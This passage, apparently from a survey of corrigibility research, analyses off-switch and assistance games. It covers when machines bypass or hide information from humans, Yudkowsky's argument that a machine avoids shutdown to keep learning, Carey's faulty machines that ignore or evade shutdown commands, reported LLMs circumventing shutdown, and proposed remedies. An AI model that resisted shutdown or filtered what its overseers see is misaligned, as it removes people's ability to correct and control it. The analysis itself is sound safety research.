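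Garber and colleagues also state the converse for off-switch games: an arrangement that is at least as good in every such game must be more informative. That claim is too strong, because an off-switch game has only two outcomes. Suppose that there are three possible states and the machine observes nothing. Survey A tells the human the true state half the time and nothing otherwise. Survey B always rules out one of the two false states. Let $v_i$ be the gain from acting in state $i$ multiplied by the probability of that state, and write $x^+$ for $\max(x,0)$. Survey A is at least as good for every choice between two outcomes, because

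$$(v_1+v_2)^+ + (v_1+v_3)^+ + (v_2+v_3)^+ \;\le\; v_1^+ + v_2^+ + v_3^+ + (v_1+v_2+v_3)^+$$

for any three numbers. Yet no added noise can turn A into B, since B never rules out the true state and A half the time gives no help in avoiding it. B is better for someone with three options, such as a contestant who must name a state that is false. The argument about deference needs only the direction that does hold.

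### A better informed human and less deference

Since the machine always waits for a human who knows everything it knows, one might expect it to wait more often as she learns more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a variant of the File Deletion Game. The operating system is now 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
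|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 2, she allows the code. If it is 1, the code is bad on average, whether it is type A (−0.5) or type B (−1), so she stops it. Given these answers, waiting is worth 1 to the machine with either type, while running the code unasked is worth 2/3 with type A and 1/3 with type B. The machine always waits, and the payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. (An appendix to the paper gives 2/3, which does not fit the table.)

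Suppose she can now see the whole version number. With type B, she can stop the code on 1.0 and allow it on 1.1, which recovers the +3. With type A, the same answers are wrong on both versions, because she stops code worth 1 on 1.0 and allows code worth −2 on 1.1. Waiting with type A is now worth (−2 + 3)/3 = 1/3, while running it without asking is still worth 2/3. The machine therefore runs type A without asking and waits only with type B, and the expected payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

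Her extra knowledge makes her a better judge of type B and a worse judge of type A. The machine knows which type it has, so it consults her only about the type she is good at judging. If a designer required it to wait every time, the payoff would be 7/6, which is still more than she got when she saw only the first digit.

### A less informed machine

Reducing what the machine knows can also reduce deference. Another of Garber and colleagues' examples concerns an assistant that offers to fix bugs in a programmer's code and sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The code has few, some or many bugs, with equal probability:

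| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

Novices accept the offer and experts decline it. An assistant that can tell all three levels apart waits if there are few or some bugs, and fixes the code unasked if there are many, because then even an expert benefits. This is perfect play, with a payoff of 11/6. If the assistant cannot distinguish some bugs from many, fixing the code unasked is worth 2 on average across those two levels and waiting is worth 1.75, so it waits only when there are few bugs. It now defers in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and the payoff falls to 5/3.

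These examples can be compared by what it would cost to make the machine wait every time:

| Game | Payoff if the machine always waits | Best joint payoff | How often the machine then waits | Payoff if it always waits and reports all it sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File Deletion Game | 1 | 1.75 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Three versions, human sees the first digit | 1 | 1 | Always | 1 |
| Three versions, human sees the whole number | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1/2 | 1.67 |
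| Bug fixing, machine sees three levels | 1.5 | 1.83 | 2/3 | 1.83 |
| Bug fixing, machine sees two levels | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1/3 | 1.67 |

### Too few messages

The last column assumes that the machine can report everything. A channel that carries only part of what it knows can make it wait less than no channel at all. In Garber and colleagues' example, the machine may face either of two rare cases or a common one. Here the rare cases have a probability of 5 per cent each. The human sees one of four equally likely signals of her own. Each entry in the table is the payoff from acting multiplied by the probability of the machine's case, so adding up the entries where the action happens and dividing by 4 gives the expected payoff:

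| Human's signal | Rare case 1 | Rare case 2 | Common case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the machine should always wait. The human then allows the action only on signal 4, for a payoff of 30/4 = 7.5. If the machine can send one of two messages, it should act on its own in the common case and otherwise wait, using the message to tell her which of the two rare cases has come up. The payoff rises to 39.5/4 = 9.875, and the machine waits one time in ten instead of always. With a third message it can identify all three cases, and always waiting is optimal again, with a payoff of 10.375.

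The table has 1.5 where the paper has 1. With 1, the machine could do equally well by always waiting and sending the same message in the common case and a rare case, so Garber and colleagues' claim that deference must fall needs the small change to 1.5.

Garber and colleagues also give an example in which taking a one-bit channel away from the human makes the machine wait in 20 per cent of cases instead of 40. This is less worrying than it sounds, because without her message the machine also stops acting without asking, and switches itself off instead. They count anything other than waiting as less deference, but a machine that shuts down does not take a decision away from anyone in the way that a machine that acts does.

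### A human who reads nothing into the question

When a machine waits only if its code is modern, the human can infer from its waiting that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe this as implicit communication. They also study a human who ignores this signal and decides based only on her own observation. They consider her more realistic, since people in experiments on strategic games usually reason only one or two steps ahead. Her rule is also easy to compute, whereas finding the best joint policy is NP-hard.

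In the File Deletion Game, the three-version game and the bug-fixing game, she would give the same answers as the fully rational human. The machine therefore bypasses her in those games whether or not she draws subtle conclusions from being asked, because she must give one answer for several cases that the machine can tell apart.

Ignoring the machine does, however, cost her the guarantee that information is harmless. In a further example, all six states are again equally likely:

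| Human's row | Machine sees A | Machine sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose she can tell only whether she is in row 3. When she is not in row 3, acting is worth 1/4 on average, so she says yes. The machine, knowing this, waits when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B. The payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

If she can identify all three rows, she finds that row 2 is worth −1/2 on average and says no there. That average includes the −3 under B, which the machine would have prevented. Once she says no in row 2, the machine does best to wait in both cases, and the payoff falls to (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. A human who knew that the machine waits only when it sees A would say yes in row 2 and get 1/2 with either observation.

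The theorem does not apply because the human ignores part of her evidence, the fact that the machine asked. Giving the machine more information still cannot hurt, because her rule stays the same whatever the machine does. The machine can therefore treat her as part of its environment, which makes this a single-agent decision problem again.

### Hiding things from the human

A machine that assists such a human would do better if she saw less. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* when a machine that shares the human's payoff would interfere with what she observes. They call an action interfering if another action has the same effect on the world and the reward but gives her a more informative signal, in Blackwell's sense.

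Often the machine has the opposite incentive. Suppose it tries to install a program, which works half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. If she doesn't know whether it succeeded, she does not run the experiment and gets 0. If the machine turns on logging, so that she sees any error message, she gets 0.5 on average. The best machine therefore reveals its errors. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human approval, where Lang and others, including Emmons and Russell, found in a 2024 paper that a system can gain by hiding error messages. Emmons and colleagues also prove that a machine with no private information never needs to interfere.

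A machine that has private information may need to hide some of what the human would otherwise see. In the main example, a human lists the available versions of a software package and installs one. Only some versions are compatible with her other software, and only the machine knows which. It cannot send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If two of five available versions are compatible, she picks a compatible one 40 per cent of the time from the full list and every time from a list that shows only those two. In every optimal pair of policies, the machine removes entries, although she would learn more about what is available from the full list.

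Emmons and colleagues resolve this apparent case of information with negative value by judging the machine's whole policy instead of the single action. If the human knows that the machine removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible, but not from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies never interferes when interference is judged this way. Their proof resembles Blackwell's. If a policy gives her less information than another with the same effects, they replace it with the more informative one and let her add the missing noise herself.

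The result requires her to respond optimally, and they describe two situations in which she doesn't:

- **She chooses only for the immediate result.** She picks one of two computers for a job, and both are of the same general type. The machine will later have to choose between the two types for her, and it doesn't know which she prefers. If it makes one of the computers look like the other type, her choice will reveal her preference. She could convey this without any interference, for instance by picking the first computer if she prefers one type and the second if she prefers the other, but the two would need to have agreed on such a code. If both can send messages freely, the machine has no need to interfere.
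- **She makes mistakes.** One of two command options is better than the other, by either 1 or 7. The machine can show her a manual that gives the exact difference, or a summary that says only which option is better. Suppose that she is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$. With the summary, she expects a difference of 4, errs 1.8 per cent of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she errs 27 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 and almost never when it is 7, and gets 3.86. So the machine shows her the summary.

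Emmons and colleagues avoid the word deception because a human who knows the machine's policy can still form accurate probabilities, even when the machine interferes with what she observes. This offers limited reassurance, since people seldom know a machine's policy. Emmons and colleagues also argue that interference will matter even where machines can send messages, which take time to read and may be misunderstood. In simulations where human and machine each know part of what a product is worth, hiding products from the human conveys the machine's knowledge but deprives her of some of her own. The more the machine knows privately, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

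### How much was already in team theory

The payoff results come from team theory and Blackwell's comparison of experiments. Lehrer and colleagues had already extended that comparison to parties with a common payoff, and Garber and colleagues present their own version as a corollary. Emmons and colleagues go further by letting players act repeatedly and influence what each other sees. The earlier results they cite concern a single simultaneous move.

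Team theory helps explain why a machine sometimes bypasses a rational human. The best rules for a team use what each member knows. If members cannot pool their observations, the best rules may let one of them decide some cases alone.

The older theorem neither implies nor rules out that deference can move in the opposite direction from information. It concerns payoffs and doesn't restrict how often a particular action is best. The driller drilled every time with no survey, 40 per cent of the time with a survey that reported whether the payoff was above 20, and 60 per cent of the time with a perfect survey. Waiting for a human is one action in the joint policy, and it can become more or less common in the same way.

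Garber and colleagues added the question of how each side's information affects the machine's choice to defer, the action that matters for control. Their counterexamples show that a designer cannot always get deference by keeping people well informed and machines uncertain, although the original off-switch result could suggest otherwise. They built the examples by hand and leave open whether such cases are common in practice.

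They also give a reason to care about deference even where bypassing the human raises her payoff. The model's payoff may only approximate what she values, so a policy that maximises it may not be best for her. A designer worried about this could require the machine to always wait. In the File Deletion Game, this lowers the payoff by 0.75 per task if the machine cannot describe its code to her. If it can, and reading the description does not lower her payoff, always waiting also maximises the model's payoff.

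## What happens to deference when the uncertainty is resolved

In the off-switch game, a machine has a reason to defer only while it is unsure whether its action would be good for the human. In an assistance game it also learns about her as it goes along, so that reason weakens over time. Suppose a machine expects its action to be worth 1 to a human who never makes mistakes, and its beliefs are normal:

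| Standard deviation | Probability that the action is bad for her | Incentive to defer, Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.396 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

Halving the standard deviation cuts the incentive by a factor of about 5, then about 20, then more than 2,000.

It doesn't take much evidence to remove most of the machine's incentive to defer. Suppose it starts with a normal prior over the human's utility for an action, with a standard deviation of 2, and each human choice it observes gives it a measurement of that utility with a normal error of the same size. After $n$ observations its standard deviation is $2/\sqrt{n+1}$, which is 1 after three observations and 0.5 after fifteen. If it expects the action to be worth 1 throughout, its gain from deferring after fifteen observations is about a hundredth of what it was at the start.

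The value-of-information theorem gives the exact rate of exchange. Let $e$ be whatever the machine learns before it decides whether to defer, and let $\Delta_e$ be its incentive afterwards. With a rational human and one proposed action,

$$\Delta = (V_1 - V_0) + E[\Delta_e],$$

where $V_1 - V_0$ is the value of $e$. The equation holds because Δ is the value of perfect information, which is worth the same whether it arrives in one stage or two. Suppose Rob could find out from Alice's old reviews whether the hotel is worth more than 20 to her. That would be worth 6 to him, as it was to the driller, so his average incentive to defer would fall from 8 to 2. A particular review could still raise it, for instance by making him less sure about a hotel he had been confident about. On average, though, whatever he learns elsewhere comes out of what he could have gained by asking her.

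### A machine that is certain

Corollary 1 in *The Off-Switch Game* deals with a machine that puts all its probability on a single value of $U$. For such a machine, waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational. Its incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} -U\,(1-\pi(U)) & \text{if } U > 0,\\ U\,\pi(U) & \text{if } U < 0.\end{cases}$$

(The paper prints the two conditions the other way round, which would make Δ non-negative for every human.) Neither line can be above 0. If Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 10 to Alice and she refuses good hotels 2 per cent of the time, he expects to lose 0.2 by asking. If she never errs, he neither gains nor loses by asking. A machine that is certain what a rational human wants is therefore as indifferent to its switch as the machine Soares and colleagues designed, and any small benefit from removing the switch would be enough to make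 it do so.

Certainty about $U$ requires more than certainty about someone's preferences. Rob could know exactly what Alice wants from a hotel without knowing that builders have just started work next door. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this point to argue that a machine that knows human preferences can still need an off switch, since a human may know a fact the machine lacks that makes its plan disastrous.

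### Avoiding shutdown in order to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the work on *Corrigibility* began, argues that uncertainty about objectives does not solve the shutdown problem even while the uncertainty lasts. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The standard statement is the entry of that name in the online encyclopedia Arbital.

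The argument starts with a machine that thinks one of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, is the right one. It also believes that people know which one, in the sense that they will pursue it fairly well if left alone. It begins to optimise $U_1$ and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that $U_1$ is wrong and that $U_2$ and $U_3$ are equally likely.

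Arbital gives no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the machine could score at most 100 on the correct function, and would score 0 on it by pursuing a wrong one. The best compromise between $U_2$ and $U_3$ scores 55 on either. People are less capable than the machine, but they would score 70 on whichever function is correct.

| Policy | Value if $U_2$ is correct | Value if $U_3$ is correct | Expected value |
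|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Continue with $U_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Switch to $U_2$ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 3. Switch to $U_3$ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 4. Optimise the average of $U_2$ and $U_3$ | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 5. Shut down and leave it to people | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 6. Avoid shutdown, learn which is correct, then optimise it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If the machine had only the first five policies, it would shut down, even though it considers people worse at the job. With more candidate functions, the case for shutting down looks stronger. If there were a thousand candidate functions with nothing in common, any choice the machine made now would be worth about 0.1 on average, and people would only have to do better than that for shutting down to be the better choice.

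The sixth policy removes this advantage. The delay reduces its value by 5 points, but the machine then does what people would have done, and does it better. With this delay, the policy beats shutdown whenever the machine expects to identify the right function more than 75 per cent of the time, so the machine doesn't have to learn perfectly. Adding more candidate functions does not help people, as long as the machine can still find out which is correct.

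In the original off-switch game the sixth policy could not win. The only possible outcomes were the action and no action, and a reliable Alice already picks the better one, so no method could get Rob more than 18. Yudkowsky's example is different because shutting down loses the machine's abilities as well as preventing its mistakes. Under both remaining functions, some outcome is better than being off, and pressing the button cannot produce it. Freedman and Gleave's 100-round game had the same structure, which is why their machine idled for a round instead of obeying.

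Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it an important limitation of their model that the machine can learn about the objective only from whether the human presses the off switch. If it had other sources of information, they write, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

### Why the prospect of learning matters now

This problem arises even before the machine has finished learning. The machine chooses the sixth policy at the moment the programmers walk towards the button, when it still gives $U_2$ and $U_3$ equal probability. Savage's sure-thing principle explains why. Staying on is better if $U_2$ is correct and also if $U_3$ is correct, so the machine should stay on without knowing which is correct.

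Arbital concludes from this that a sufficiently intelligent machine whose beliefs will eventually settle on some function $T$ should behave as corrigibly or incorrigibly as a machine that had $T$ from the start. This seems right about the shutdown button but too strong about everything else, because a machine that does not yet know $T$ still has reason to ask questions and to put off anything it cannot undo. Freedman and Gleave observe in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that the disobedient machines in their games typically pause and wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out a plan that a human has rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. If someone wants a machine off because it is dangerous, its waiting for more data does not remove the danger, but it does leave time to try something else.

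Could designers prevent the sixth policy by making the machine's uncertainty impossible to resolve? Arbital considers two ways of trying:

- The machine might believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about which function is correct. But it agreed to shut down only because it expected people to pursue the correct function afterwards, and if they would, then watching them is informative.
- People might behave in the same way whichever function is correct, because what they do is fairly good by all of them. Then the machine can probably find something that is even better by all of them, and it has no need to hand over.

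Some uncertainty may remain unresolved. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a machine watches a rational human take an action that is optimal under two goals. If it starts with even odds, and one goal has a single optimal action while the other has two, its confidence in the first goal rises only to two thirds. The paper calls this limit an inference ceiling. But this uncertainty does not preserve deference, because a machine that expects to learn nothing more acts on the average of its candidate functions.

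The same problem arises when people try to change the machine's prior. Suppose the programmers realise that they left out a fourth function, $U_4$, and ask to add it. $U_4$ is not a candidate under the machine's present beliefs, so time spent pursuing it would be worth nothing, while keeping the old prior is worth 95. The machine will resist the change just as one with a fixed objective would. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* says that an assistance game provides a single level of corrigibility. People can correct the machine's beliefs about the objective, but not the rules it uses to form them.

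### If the prior is sound

Whether this is bad for people depends on whether the machine is right. Suppose the prior includes their actual preferences and the machine's model of their behaviour is accurate. If the machine then declines to shut down, it is because people would get 95 instead of 70, measured by their own preferences. It has taken a decision away from them, which some people would object to whatever the payoff, but it has not made them worse off by the standard the model uses.

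The loss is just as small in the one-action game. If a machine with a standard deviation of 0.5 stops asking the human, and its beliefs are accurate, she loses 0.004 per action on average. That average includes the roughly one action in 44 that turns out badly for her, usually by a little.

A sound prior would also make the switch less necessary. Arbital grants that if designers could write down a prior that reliably led a superintelligent machine to people's true values, the whole problem of aligning it would reduce to building a machine with that prior. The designers could even run the learning first and inspect the result before connecting it to anything that acts.

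### If the prior is wrong

When the prior is misspecified, the machine's estimate of the loss from not asking can differ from the actual loss. The machine with a standard deviation of 0.5 calculates that skipping the question loses 0.004, but if the action is really worth −50 to the human, she loses 50. The machine will skip the question if the burden of asking exceeds 0.004, or if there is even a fairly small chance that the human answers mistakenly.

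More evidence may not correct the error. Suppose Rob's prior gives equal weight to two accounts of Alice: she cares about price and would refuse 30 per cent of his proposals, or she cares about location and would refuse 10 per cent. In fact she can't stand noise, Rob keeps proposing hotels on busy roads, and she refuses 90 per cent of them. After five refusals in a row, the odds in favour of price are $3^5 = 243$ to 1, so Rob is 99.6 per cent sure that she cares about price. Yet if she did, the probability of five refusals in a row would be only about 0.2 per cent. This poor fit doesn't make Rob less confident, because updating compares only the hypotheses in his prior with one another.

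If Rob had started with 1 per cent on noise and divided the rest equally, the same five refusals would have raised the probability of noise to 83 per cent. Evidence can quickly raise a small positive probability, but it cannot change a probability of zero.

Carey analysed a set of games in which the machine may have the wrong reward function. A risky action is worth 2 to the human if a parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. A safe action is worth 1. Only the human knows θ, and she tells the machine which action to take. In 90 per cent of cases the machine has the right reward function and only needs to learn θ. In the other 10 per cent a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the machine believes, without suspecting an error, that the risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1.

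The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever she tells it, because it ranks both 2 and 54 above 1. That is harmless if θ is 0, but 5 per cent of the time she loses 50, which takes 2.5 off the average. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, her average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05, so she would do better not to switch the machine on.

Carey then adds a shutdown command that she can give after the machine has started on the risky path:

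| Design | What the faulty machine does | Can the human expect a positive result? |
|---|---|---|
| It decides for itself whether to obey the command | Ignores it | No |
| It has a hard-coded rule to obey the command | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 with a simple strategy |
| The same rule, but it can take a route on which she cannot give the command | Takes that route | No |
| The same, plus a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a machine without the fault | No, zero |
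| The same, with a reward that only makes it indifferent to shutdown, and the detour costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, but the detour pays a little | Takes the detour | No |

The first row directly tests Russell's idea. The shutdown command has no effect because, under the faulty machine's reward function, shutting down is a mistake for either value of θ. The machine's model of humans includes occasional random choices, so it attributes the command to chance. The command carries no information for the machine because a command is informative only if it makes sense under at least one of the machine's hypotheses.

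The last two rows also count against the indifference approach. Once the machine reaches the button, it is indifferent between being on and being off, so a trivial gain or loss along the way determines whether it gets there. Together, the failures violate all four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent: it should shut down when told to, have no incentive to prevent the command, have no incentive to cause it, and build other agents only if they obey the command too.

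These results do not contradict the theorems about deference and obedience, which assume that the machine's posterior over θ is correct. Carey objects that a shutdown button exists for the cases where the other safeguards have failed. A button that works only if the prior and the reward function have no errors works only when people are least likely to need it. The test that Milli and colleagues use to detect missing features doesn't solve this problem. Carey imagines a machine that cannot tell a good action from a bad one because its software gives both the same label. It predicts the human's choices perfectly during the trial period, passes the test, and then takes the bad action every time, so if the good action is shutting down, it never shuts down again.

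Carey's examples show what can go wrong but not how likely it is, because the sign error and the 10 per cent are assumptions. Gleave points out in the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that any design fails under some bug. He adds that, to the best of his knowledge, Hadfield-Menell and the other inventors of the assistance game never believed that it solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned in general terms that a machine overconfident about utilities will be hard to correct, and they left misspecified models to future work. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe a safer system within the assistance-game framework. It would have a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much of the rest of the system were wrong.

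### Russell's answers to Yudkowsky

Russell and Yudkowsky debated this point in 2022, and Scott Alexander published the exchange in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's argument with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine has a reason to consult people while it is uncertain about the colour, but no longer has that reason once they have told it their favourite is red.

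Russell replied that avoiding shutdown in order to observe is itself an action, and that the off-switch result applies to it as much as to any other. Unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine should announce it and give people the chance to say no. (If it is guaranteed to be harmless, he asks, what is the problem?)

This reply is better than it may first appear when applied to the six policies. A rational human who knew that the sixth policy was worth 95 to her would approve it over a shutdown worth 70. If she refused, the machine would learn that the policy was worth less than 70. Proposing the policy would therefore be at least as good as carrying it out unasked, by the same reasoning as Theorem 1.

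But the reply works only if the machine thinks the sixth policy might be worse than shutting down. If its beliefs include only $U_2$ and $U_3$, it is certain that the policy is worth 95 and that any refusal would be a mistake. If it expects a mistaken refusal 10 per cent of the time, proposing the policy has an expected loss of 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, so it will go ahead without asking. The programmers want to shut it down because they think that none of its candidates is right, but its beliefs rule out that explanation.

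Alexander identifies the same source of disagreement. He thinks Russell is right if the machine cannot end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of human preferences, and Yudkowsky is right if it can. He declines to say which of them has the better case.

Russell considers the bad outcome far-fetched. He thinks the machine would become certain of a terrible objective only if someone gave it a prior under which people must want paperclips in one of three colours. He starts from a weak prior, so the machine's beliefs converge slowly, and in the meantime it acts cautiously and asks permission. If the prior were slightly wrong and the machine maximised a function 0.1 per cent different from the real one, he expects people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, much more than they would manage unaided.

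Yudkowsky answers that the machine stops exploring when more information is no longer worth the resources needed to get it, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can predict this and protect itself beforehand. He also believes that any learning rule people currently know how to write down will lead the machine to settle on an average function so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

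The two disagree partly about what a small error is. Suppose the machine's function $U'$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the true function $U^*$, for any outcome at all. Let $x'$ be the outcome the machine chooses and $x^*$ the best one. Then

$$U^*(x') \ge U'(x') - \varepsilon \ge U'(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge U^*(x^*) - 2\varepsilon,$$

so people lose at most $2\varepsilon$, much as Russell expects. The bound fails if $U'$ is accurate for ordinary outcomes and wrong about unusual ones. A function could capture 999 of the 1,000 things people care about, and a powerful optimiser might sacrifice the last one completely to gain a little on the others. Russell's own plan for the climate, the one that turns the sky orange, is an example. So a machine's success at predicting what people want in everyday situations is weak evidence that its function is close enough in the sense the bound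 requires.

Yudkowsky and Russell each accept part of the other's argument. Yudkowsky agrees that having a machine learn preferences is progress over writing them down, because a rule that could learn them correctly is almost certainly far simpler than the preferences themselves. But he objects that an imperfect rule would produce a machine that nobody can stop, while a perfect one would produce what he calls a sovereign, a machine so well aligned that stopping it is unnecessary. Russell does not dispute that a machine with a fixed and supposedly known objective won't want people to switch it off, but he thinks Yudkowsky has only repeated this point with a badly chosen prior. A participant in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a discussion on LessWrong, does not find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling, but accepts that uncertainty about utility matters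 only while there is more to learn about it.

### How much of the problem is classical

The core of the problem is old. Decision analysts would have predicted from the 1961 formula that the incentive to defer shrinks as the machine learns, just as a driller who has read the survey will not pay to read it again. Yudkowsky's stopping rule is close to the one Chajewska and colleagues programmed in 2000. The damage a wrong prior can do isn't new either, because the theorem always relied on the chooser's own probabilities.

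The sixth policy is another case of the earlier inequality $V_1 \ge D$. Here $V_1$ is 95 and $D$ is 70, so being bound loses 25. The inequality holds as long as the machine trusts its own updating and has at least as many options as the people who would take over.

Arbital's entry goes beyond the classical results by discussing what a machine would have to believe to accept shutdown for the same reason people want it. The programmers think the machine will reach the wrong conclusion even after it has taken all the evidence into account, including the evidence that they think so. The goal is for the machine to believe this about itself. This is difficult because the machine can update on any such doubt that is specific enough to state, and it will then again consider its own judgement the best available.

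Neth's work on doubts about updating suggests that part of this is possible. Suppose the machine with the six policies gives a 10 per cent probability to a flaw in its reasoning that would make its final conclusion worthless. It then values the sixth policy at 85.5, still more than 70. Suppose it also believes the programmers reach for the button 90 per cent of the time if the flaw exists and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. When they reach for it, the probability of a flaw rises to two thirds, the value of carrying on falls to about 32, and the machine shuts down.

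This machine defers for something like the right reason, but only because its designers thought of the flaw, gave it a fair probability and got the two percentages about right. If the machine believed it could test itself for the flaw, it would do better to avoid shutdown, run the test, and carry on if it passed. A flaw that also distorted how the machine interpreted the programmers' behaviour would go undetected. To defer reliably, the machine would have to doubt every method it might use to resolve its uncertainty, except shutting down.

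Arbital compares this with a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. A man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, has told him that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. Some non-standard decision theories can represent his position, but Arbital reports no known way for a designer to adapt their reasoning to make a machine accept shutdown.

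### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty alone

Other researchers look for a machine that accepts shutdown whatever it has learned. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, approaches the question by proving what stands in the way. A machine in Thornley's model can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Under conditions that look innocuous, Thornley proves three theorems:

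1. A machine that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one.
2. A machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. A machine patient enough to be useful will pay a price now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

A safe machine must therefore violate one of the conditions. Thornley reviewed them briefly and found none that designers could drop to get a machine that was clearly safer and clearly still useful. One candidate is completeness, the assumption that for any two options the machine either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Without it, the machine can have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, in which it doesn't rank the two at all. If one option improves slightly, an indifferent machine will prefer it, while a machine with a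 gap may still have no preference. In Carey's last example, a trivial gain was enough to make an indifferent machine avoid its button. A machine with a preferential gap between being on and being off could still have no preference after such a gain, though designers would have to train it to have that gap and stay useful.

Another approach is to rank obedience above everything else. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a machine five separate utility functions, which reward it for deferring, for keeping people's access to the switch, for telling the truth, for having little impact on the world, and for doing its task. Weights put them in strict order, with the task last. For example, if the task can never earn more than 100 points and disobeying always loses 1,000, no amount of success at the task makes disobedience worthwhile, however sure the machine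 is of what people want. Nayebi proves that this produces exact corrigibility in one round of the partially observable off-switch game, where Garber and colleagues had found that a machine with a single shared payoff sometimes bypasses the human.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. A machine can respond perfectly to its switch and do harm until somebody presses it, and another can do good while ignoring the switch. Russell tried to derive corrigibility from benefit to people. When the two are separated, obedience no longer follows from anything the machine learns about people, so designers have to specify it correctly themselves. This is a smaller job than specifying all human preferences, and it resembles Carey's small verified module, but a sign error in the first utility function would be as bad as the one in Carey's games.

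Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, make the ranking absolute by using utilities in which the shutdown instruction is infinitely more important than the task. A machine with these utilities compares two options by compliance first, and considers the task only to break ties. Ordinary utilities, by contrast, are Archimedean, which means that enough small gains always add up to more than any large one. So if finishing tasks has any value, some amount of it outweighs an instruction to shut down. As motivation, the authors cite experiments in which large language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

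Under uncertainty, a machine with a strict priority of this kind would reject any way of doing a task that carried a one-in-a-billion higher risk of failing to comply, however much better it was. Almost every action changes some risk by that much, so designers would have to tell the machine which risks to ignore, or accept large finite weights like Nayebi's.

Benavoli and colleagues keep uncertainty for the rest of the machine's work, and they also use incomplete preferences, but in the human. Someone choosing between two options that she cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes she can always compare them will treat this as error, and the more error it sees, the less reason it has to defer to her. Letting her answer that she cannot choose removes this misleading evidence of error.

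Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, leave the machine's original policy unchanged and add a layer that learns when to ask. At each step, the machine chooses whether to act or ask while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. Penalties for unsafe actions, and small ones for asking and overseeing, give both a reason to coordinate. In a simulated grid with lava, the machine learned to ask, and the human to oversee, only near the lava. The machine reached its goal without a violation, even though the human could only pick random moves that avoided the lava. In a more realistic test, with two language models playing the machine and the human, the method reduced safety violations.

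The machine in this game defers without a prior over human preferences, so its deference does not depend on staying uncertain about them. It keeps asking because of a penalty that the designers choose, and if that penalty missed some kind of harm, the machine would have no reason to ask about that harm. If it decides to act, the rules do not let the human intervene.
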